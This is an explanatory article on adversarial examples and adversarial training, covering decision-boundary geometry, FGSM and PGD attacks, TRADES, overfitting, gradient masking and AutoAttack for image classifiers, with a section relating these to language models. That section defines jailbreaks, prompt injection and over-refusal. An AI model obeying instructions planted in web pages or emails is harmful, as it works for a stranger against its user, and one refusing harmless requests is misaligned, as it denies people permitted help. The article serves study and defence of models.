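# Adversarial training and robust decision boundaries, from image classifiers to language models

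## Decision boundaries and the small changes that cross them

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An attack program alters training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered inputs paired with the correct answers. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They have since applied it to language models, with different aims. A chatbot should refuse harmful requests however the user words them, and it should not follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email.

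Both uses involve a boundary between categories and inputs that lie too close to it. For image classifiers, we can define both the boundary and closeness to it exactly.

### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as deer, dog and truck, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, then picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, because its sign can indicate the class.

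Each picture is then a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer switches from one class to another. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of points x where two class scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). An input's margin is its distance to the nearest decision boundary.

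An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Geometrically, it is a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses this fact to estimate margins, since an input's margin can be no larger than its distance to any adversarial example an attack has found. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no adversarial examples nearby, because the search may have missed one.

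Two definitions of distance are in common use. The ℓ∞ distance (read "ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|, where δ is the list of changes. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²). The two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. A change that turns just one colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both measures. A change that shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 but an ℓ2 size of 1.74.

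Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. Researchers call such a limit the perturbation budget, written ε. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust classifiers, uses the customary ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. Black-box attacks are more practical, but evaluators also run white-box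 attacks to find out what a worst-case adversary could do.

A claim of robustness holds only for its own threat model. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a classifier with wide ℓ∞ margins may still fail on the rotated image.

### The discovery

People were fooling classifiers on purpose before deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues point to two 2004 papers on linear spam filters, which a spammer could get past by adding innocent words to a message. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks for images and gave adversarial examples their name. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method that year. The present field dates from the Szegedy paper and the explanation that followed it a year later.

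Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation algorithm to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. In photographs, the changes were invisible. The network classified several quite different pictures, each altered in this way, as "ostrich".

Their most telling comparison used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly legible to people but left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a change must therefore have mattered far more than its size.

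An altered image made to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or one trained on a different part of the data. The mistakes are therefore not just accidental blind spots unique to each network. An attacker who cannot look inside the target can build a substitute model, make altered images that fool it, and try them on the target.

### Many small changes that add up

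In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are too linear, and that linearity in a space with many dimensions is enough to make adversarial attacks possible. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. On that view, the space around each image contains countless tiny pockets of error, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, and an attack finds one of them.

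A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = Σ w_i x_i, so a change δ to the inputs adds w·δ to the score. If no input may move by more than ε, the score shifts most when every input moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. It grows in proportion to n even though the limit ε on each input stays the same.

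For example, suppose a classifier takes the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale picture as inputs, and each of its weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". One picture has a score of 2.

- **ℓ2 margin.** The shortest way to lower the score runs straight against the weight vector. That vector has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 1, and the margin is 2.
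- **ℓ∞ margin.** The absolute weights add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Moving every pixel by ε therefore lowers the score by 100ε, and the margin is 2/100 = 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255.

A budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, lowers the score by about 3.1. It falls from 2 to −1.1 and the cat becomes a dog. (This assumes that no pixel is already so close to black or white that it cannot move.)

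The two margins describe the same change, since changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. A mid-grey image of this size has an ℓ2 length of about 50, so the attack moves it by about 4% of its length.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this contrast on the digits. The attack's effect also depends heavily on the number of inputs. If the picture has only 100 pixels and the weights are ±0.1, so that the weight vector still has length 1, the 8/255 budget shifts the score by only 0.31. With a million pixels and weights of ±0.001, it shifts the score by 31.

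Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with a budget of 0.25. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of this size.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that they behave almost linearly near an image. If so, an attacker can calculate once how the error responds to each pixel, then change all the pixels together in a single step. If adversarial examples lay only in scattered pockets, this step should miss them most of the time. But on MNIST, it made one kind of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

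The linear account also explains why different networks fail on the same altered inputs. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar effective weights, so shifting an input in a direction that fools one network also fools the others. When the deep network and a simple linear model both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear account doesn't explain all of the deep network's mistakes.

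The same paper also reports results for a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to a stored prototype. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. The network was inaccurate on the altered digits but appropriately unsure about them. This distinction between accuracy and confidence becomes important for language models.

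Later work has supported the part of the account about high dimensions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, typically have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d the number of values in it. In the proof, the score at a given input is at most some constant a. Its slope there is at least some constant C, and the slope hardly changes within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far in the direction of steepest descent lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. This distance stays constant while the input's length grows with √d, so it is of order ‖x‖/√d. The theorem covers only networks with smooth activation functions and random weights, before any training. It therefore shows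 that small margins can arise without a flaw in the training data, but not how training changes them.

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary directly in trained networks. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the direction in which the boundary was nearest, then for the nearest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. If errors sat in isolated pockets, it should have jumped after the first direction or two. For a normally trained network, an ℓ2 change of 0.25 along the nearest direction cut accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and the same change along the tenth direction still cut it to 10.48%. These results are good evidence for the broad regions that Goodfellow and colleagues had described.

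The same measurements complicate the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter as well as more distant. Linearity explains well how tiny changes add up to a large one, but it explains less well why some networks are vulnerable and others are robust.

### Why high accuracy says little about margins

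Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that fall on the correct side of the boundary, no matter how close to it they are. A larger test set won't reveal that inputs lie too close to the boundary, because ordinary variation between photographs behaves more like the coin-toss noise than like the attack, and almost never points in the direction that causes a misclassification.

A classifier can also be highly confident about an input that lies close to the decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights in the worked example by ten raises the cat's score from 2 to 20, but the boundary stays in the same place and the ℓ∞ margin is still 0.02.

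Szegedy and colleagues measured how much distortion it took to make classifiers mislabel MNIST images. Small neural networks with a test error of about 1.6% failed at an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, while a heavily constrained linear classifier with a test error of 20% failed at 0.14. By this measure, the far less accurate model had the wider margins.

Modern networks with similar accuracy on clean images can also differ in accuracy under attack. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) lists results for normally trained classifiers on a 100-class version of ImageNet, all attacked with the same budget of 0.25. DenseNet-161 and VGG-16 had nearly equal clean accuracy, at 83.3% and 82.5%, but under attack DenseNet-161 was 57.5% accurate and VGG-16 was 41.4% accurate. ResNet-50 was less accurate than VGG-16 on clean images, at 79.0%, but more accurate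 under attack, at 45.9%.

The gap between training methods is much wider. Paiton and colleagues compared two networks of identical design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, along the nearest direction they could find:

| ℓ2 size of the change | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
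| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |

A change of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, is less than half of one brightness level per value. A change of this size pushed almost half the images over the boundary of a network with 95% accuracy. The figures come from only 100 images, so the decimals mean little, but the difference between 2% and 80% is too large to be explained by sampling error. Across their experiments, Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

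### From pictures to language models

A language model first splits text into tokens, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The model then passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The list that an inner layer computes for a token is called an activation. Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text, picks one, and repeats the process.

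Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. Fine-tuning is one way they teach a chatbot refusal, or declining requests for help with something harmful. A model trained this way answers some requests and declines others, so it can also be said to have a decision boundary, though in a looser sense than an image classifier does. The model has no single output labelled "harmful", so the boundary can be observed only through how it responds to requests.

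Three kinds of failure have their own names:

- **Jailbreak:** a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.
- **Prompt injection:** text planted in data, such as a web page or an email, that the model then obeys as if it were an instruction. The boundary in question runs between instructions and data, and the planted text need not ask for anything that the model would refuse.
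- **Over-refusal:** refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when someone asks how to kill a process on a computer.

A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that methods for training models to resist malicious attacks kept improving that year and that prompt injection attacks were succeeding less often.

This geometry applies only partly to language models. A pixel value can change by 8/255, but words are discrete, and someone attacking a chatbot may rewrite the whole prompt as long as the request keeps its meaning. No known measure of distance between texts does what ℓ∞ does for images. Embeddings and activations are lists of numbers, so researchers can limit the size of changes to them and compute margins as before, but they have to test whether a wide margin there protects against rewording.

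Success is also hard to judge, because a model that refuses more jailbreaks may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or may just refuse more of everything. A similar blanket shift is easy to make in the cat classifier. Adding 1.2 to every score would protect the picture with score 2 against the 8/255 budget, but it would also misclassify as a cat every unaltered dog picture with a score between −1.2 and 0.

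The question for each method is whether hardening a boundary also makes a model better at telling the categories apart. Results from image classifiers give reason to doubt that it always does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on pictures built to make robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Four such classifiers predicted which of two categories a person would choose about as well as a coin toss, while other people's majority choice predicted it at least 85% of the time.

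## Adversarial training: learning from worst-case inputs

Ordinary training uses each image unchanged and does not consider how the network classifies nearby inputs. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the image. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and very large for a confident wrong one. The training program computes the gradient of this loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch.

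Adversarial training runs the same procedure on altered images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on clean digits and digits altered by their one-step attack, generating new altered digits as the network changed. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate above 86%, because random changes mostly cancel out. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence in its remaining mistakes.

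### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that later work builds on:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the allowed change that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The outer minimum is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low on those worst-case images. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them around 1940.

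This objective covers every attack in the threat model at once. If the inner maximum is small for some image, the loss stays small under every allowed change to that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so in practice adversarial training depends on how well its attack approximates that maximum.

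### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a simple formula. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−y·score)). As before, the worst change lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where b is a constant added to the score.

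In the cat-and-dog example, the 8/255 budget took the cat's score from 2 to −1.14, which raises the loss from 0.13 to 1.42.

To see how training could respond, suppose that the evidence in the picture is uneven. Compared with an average picture, 1,000 of the pixels differ by 0.1 in the cat's favour, and the other 9,000 differ by only about 0.011. Each group then contributes 1 to the score. But an attacker who can move each pixel by 0.031 can more than reverse the evidence in the 9,000 weak pixels, while the 1,000 strong ones keep most of theirs. If other pictures show the same pattern, it pays to set the 9,000 weights to zero:

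| Pixels in use | Sum of absolute weights | Score, unaltered | Score, attacked | Loss, unaltered | Loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 2 | −1.14 | 0.13 | 1.42 |
| The 1,000 strong ones | 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Ordinary training favors the first row, and adversarial training favors the second. The weak pixels carried real information about cats, but adversarial training makes the classifier ignore it because an attacker could fake it.

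The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles a standard penalty on large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in adversarial training it appears inside the loss instead of being added to it. Its effect therefore fades once the classifier gets an image right by a wide enough margin, while the standard penalty never goes away.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack from the previous section, moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the original image. This only approximates the worst change, because in a deep network the gradient changes from one point to the next.

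Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and measures the slope again at each one. Adversarial training with PGD treats each image as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel value at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
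5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the network's weights using the altered image and the original label.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

They also checked whether such a search comes close to the true maximum. For several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at points far apart, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. Their experiment can't rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

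Step 6 needs a justification too, because it treats the altered image as fixed although the worst change depends on the weights. Under Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because common networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In practice, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

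The resulting CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Accuracy on MNIST was 89.3% under the strongest attack, with a budget of 0.3.

Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images. Adversarial training needs a larger network because separating the whole box of allowed changes around each image takes a more complex decision boundary than separating the images alone.

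### Why one-step training can collapse

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training took about 80 hours, and that a network can be trained to a similar 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Part of the saving came from general techniques for fast training, and the rest from replacing PGD with a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

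Their results show how fragile this shortcut is. All the networks below had a budget of 8/255, and the robust accuracies come from a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts:

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
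| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the loss stopped being close to linear around each image. They measured this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for a linear function and 0 for unrelated directions, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

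FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss has a constant slope within the budget. Once the loss surface bends sharply, the single step produces images that the network classifies easily, and training continues on those. A stronger attack still finds errors because the network has learned to resist FGSM without moving the decision boundary away from the images.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by extending every change that PGD produced to the full budget, so that each pixel moved by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this kind of variety made no difference. They argued that a random start mainly shortens the average step. An FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6%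 from a random start, with both runs stopped before any collapse. At a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse. They prevented it by penalising differences between nearby gradients, but this made training three times slower than plain FGSM training.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) revisited the case for variety. They attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes and found that it could fail at 2/255 yet still do well at 6/255, because it had adapted to steps of roughly the size used in training. Their method draws random step sizes and shortens them when the loss surface starts to curve. The earlier experiment tested variety only with a multi-step search, so the two findings don't conflict. Both papers identify a large, fixed step as the danger.

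*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives a third account, based on the weights. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during a collapse and kept a running average of them. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. About three quarters of the robustness disappeared along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along that line, so minimizing it did almost nothing to move the weights back.

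Pan used this finding to build a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images falls by more than eight points. Combined with a strong one-step method, it reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49% and took about twice as long. Half of the runs without the safeguard collapsed and none of the four with it did, but Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate with the safeguard could still be as high as 53%.

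### Splitting the error in two: TRADES

An input counts towards a classifier's robust error if any allowed change to it gives a wrong answer. There are two ways this can happen. The classifier may already get the unaltered input wrong, or it may get it right but with a decision boundary less than ε away. No input can be in both groups, so the two shares add up exactly:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

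Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method, TRADES, on this identity. Their toy example shows why the two parts can conflict. In it, a line is divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct answer alternates between "yes" and "no" from one stripe to the next. A classifier that has learned every stripe has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because a change of size ε can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also only 50% because no attack can change its answer.

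The training loss has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term of the TRADES loss compares the network's output f(x) on the clean image with the correct label. The second compares f(x) with the output on x′, the altered image that changes the output most. This second term pushes the decision boundary away from the image, whichever side the image is on. Because it doesn't involve the label, TRADES can also use unlabelled images. PGD training has only one term, which compares the output on the altered image with the label.

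The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. If it is very large, the best solution is a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this weight using a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points (91.3% to 87.0%) and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points (26.5% to 44.7%). Going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0.

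A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Much of this gap was due to robust overfitting rather than a better method.

### Enlarging margins directly

Training can also widen margins by estimating each image's margin and penalising narrow ones. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues proposed this for deep networks in 2018. They estimated the margin, or distance to the boundary, as the correct class's lead in score divided by how fast that lead can shrink. This gives 2/100 = 0.02 for the cat picture, which is exact because the classifier is linear, but for a deep network the estimate is approximate, based on the slope at the image. The loss adds a penalty whenever the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

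DyART, a later and more elaborate method from Yuancheng Xu and colleagues, finds the nearest boundary point by repeated search and uses an exponential function to penalise the smallest margins much more heavily. It excludes images that the network misclassifies and starts only after a "burn-in" period of ordinary training. It also computes how the margin changes with the weights. The simpler method skips part of this calculation by treating the denominator of its estimate as a constant.

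Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, asked which of these additions matter. They trained one kind of network (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10, starting from the simple method and adding parts of DyART to it. They then attacked each network with a budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack and also one of its four components on its own, an improved version of PGD. These are the results for the most robust network of each kind, as judged by the single attack:

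| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under improved PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple, with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Simple, with burn-in and heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple, with repeated search for the boundary | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

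Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty both make a network more robust, but the last column gives little support for this. A network that falls from 49% to almost zero when the attacker tries three more attacks doesn't have wide margins. Its training probably made one attack fail, much as in catastrophic overfitting.

The constant denominator may be the cause. If training ignores it, the easiest way to raise the estimated margin is to raise the scores. This can leave the boundary where it was, as multiplying the cat classifier's weights by ten does. It can also flatten the loss so much that its slope provides little information for an attack to use.

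Only DyART kept its accuracy under all four attacks, and it lost 16 points of clean accuracy. Brooks and colleagues suspect that its more accurate gradients explain its robustness. That is plausible, but they didn't test adding only those gradients to the simple method, and they used one network design and one dataset.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues after they have fitted the training set. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that adversarially trained networks got worse on attacked test images as training continued. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust error on training images kept falling. On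 ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the robust test error rose from 62.7% at its best to 85.5%.

This robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, after which the network resists its training attack but fails under a strong one. In robust overfitting, the network resists strong attacks on its training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust error on held-out images was lowest. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Several years of apparent progress in training methods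 had therefore come largely from the choice of when to stop training. Both early checkpoints were chosen using the test images, so the 43.2% and 43.4% figures are somewhat too low.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images. Of the methods they tried, only training on additional unlabelled images was clearly better than early stopping. Later work found that averaging the weights over the course of training also helps. In Pan's 2026 comparison, which already used the best checkpoint for every method, averaging raised the result for multi-step training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10.

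### Why robust learning needs more data

Two years earlier, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had noticed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network could fit the whole training set but was only 47% accurate on test images. They argued that the dataset might be too small, and proved that in a simple model of data, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning.

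The model has two classes, one whose inputs scatter around a fixed pattern and one whose inputs scatter around its negative. For example, suppose the pattern has 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to every value. The learner isn't given the pattern, but it can use a single labelled example as its weights. The scores of new inputs from the same class then average 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

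These weights are mostly noise, however, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker lower the score by 0.5 × 41,000, or about 20,000, which is twice the typical score, so nearly every input is misclassified. Averaging 25 examples cancels much of the noise and reduces the sum to about 12,000. The same attack then lowers the score by only 6,000, and the classifier withstands it. Clean accuracy was nearly perfect in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference.

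Schmidt and colleagues showed that when one example is enough for ordinary learning, the number needed for robust learning grows as ε²√d, where d is the number of input values. They also proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than about a factor of log d. The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every value is either +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes small changes, so a robust classifier again needs few examples. MNIST's almost black-and-white digits resemble this second model, which helps explain why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

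CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers began to generate more. From 2021 onwards, several groups added millions of images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images, to their adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023 with images from a better diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 74% with 300 million synthetic images and a larger network. They also compared seven generator settings and found that less realistic images gave less robust classifiers.

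The success of synthetic images complicates the argument from scarce data. The diffusion models had themselves learned from CIFAR-10's photographs, so the images they generated contained no new observations. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every way of turning a set of examples into a classifier, including training a generator first, so in their model generating images could not overcome the limit. But it helped a great deal on real photographs. The original 50,000 images must therefore have held more information about robust boundaries than adversarial training had extracted from them directly.

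## How robustness is tested and proved

The 74% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because it is the share of test images on which four attacks all failed, and a better attack could only lower it. A proof gives a lower limit, which is the share of images on which it shows that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed. Finding the exact figure is NP-hard in general, as Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network. Researchers therefore work with one limit or the other, and the two are often far apart.

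### Why a failed attack proves little

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. If the gradient doesn't point toward an adversarial example, PGD finds none, even when the decision boundary is very close. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A simple change to the cat-and-dog classifier can mask its gradient. Suppose it outputs only +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" instead of its score. Every picture gets the same answer as before, so the cat picture's ℓ∞ margin is still 0.02. But a small change to a pixel no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Someone who tested the classifier only with PGD would think it almost perfectly robust. An attacker who uses the gradient of the original score can still fool it as easily as before.

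In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these contained a step with no usable slope, like the +1/−1 output above, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the slope. Where a defence altered the image at random before classifying it, the researchers averaged the slope over many random draws. Other defences ran such a long chain of computations that the slope shrank to nothing or grew out of control, so the researchers rewrote the search in terms of different variables.

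These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which does not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

The same paper gives five warning signs of masking: a one-step attack does better than PGD, an attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, a larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful, and attacks sometimes fail even with an unlimited budget. Later papers often treated a defence that showed none of these signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which deals with defences that inject random noise into the network. The five signs don't cover every kind of masking, so a defence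 can show none of them and still owe its apparent robustness to a hidden gradient.

### AutoAttack

Testing each defence with an attack designed for it takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed so that anyone could run it without adjusting it.

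They began with two weaknesses of PGD. Its fixed step size suits some networks and not others, and its usual loss function can unintentionally mask the gradient. For example, multiplying the cat classifier's weights by 100 raises the cat's score from 2 to 200 and lowers the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The slope of the loss is then zero too, so PGD stops, although the boundary hasn't moved.

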